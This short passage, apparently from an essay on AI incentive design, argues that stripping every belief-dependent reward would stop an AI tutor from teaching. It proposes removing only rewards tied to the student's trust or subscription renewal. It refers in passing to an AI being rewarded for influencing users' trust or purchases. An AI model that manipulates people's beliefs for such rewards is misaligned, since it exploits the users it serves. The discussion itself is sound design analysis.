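The method also doesn't suit an AI whose purpose is to inform. An AI tutor's explanations are useful because they change what the student believes, so removing every reward that depends on the student's beliefs would also remove the tutor's incentive to teach. A developer could remove only the rewards that depend on beliefs the tutor should not influence, such as how much the student trusts it or wants to renew a subscription. The developer would still have to reward correct beliefs about the subject and test students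 to find out what they have learned.
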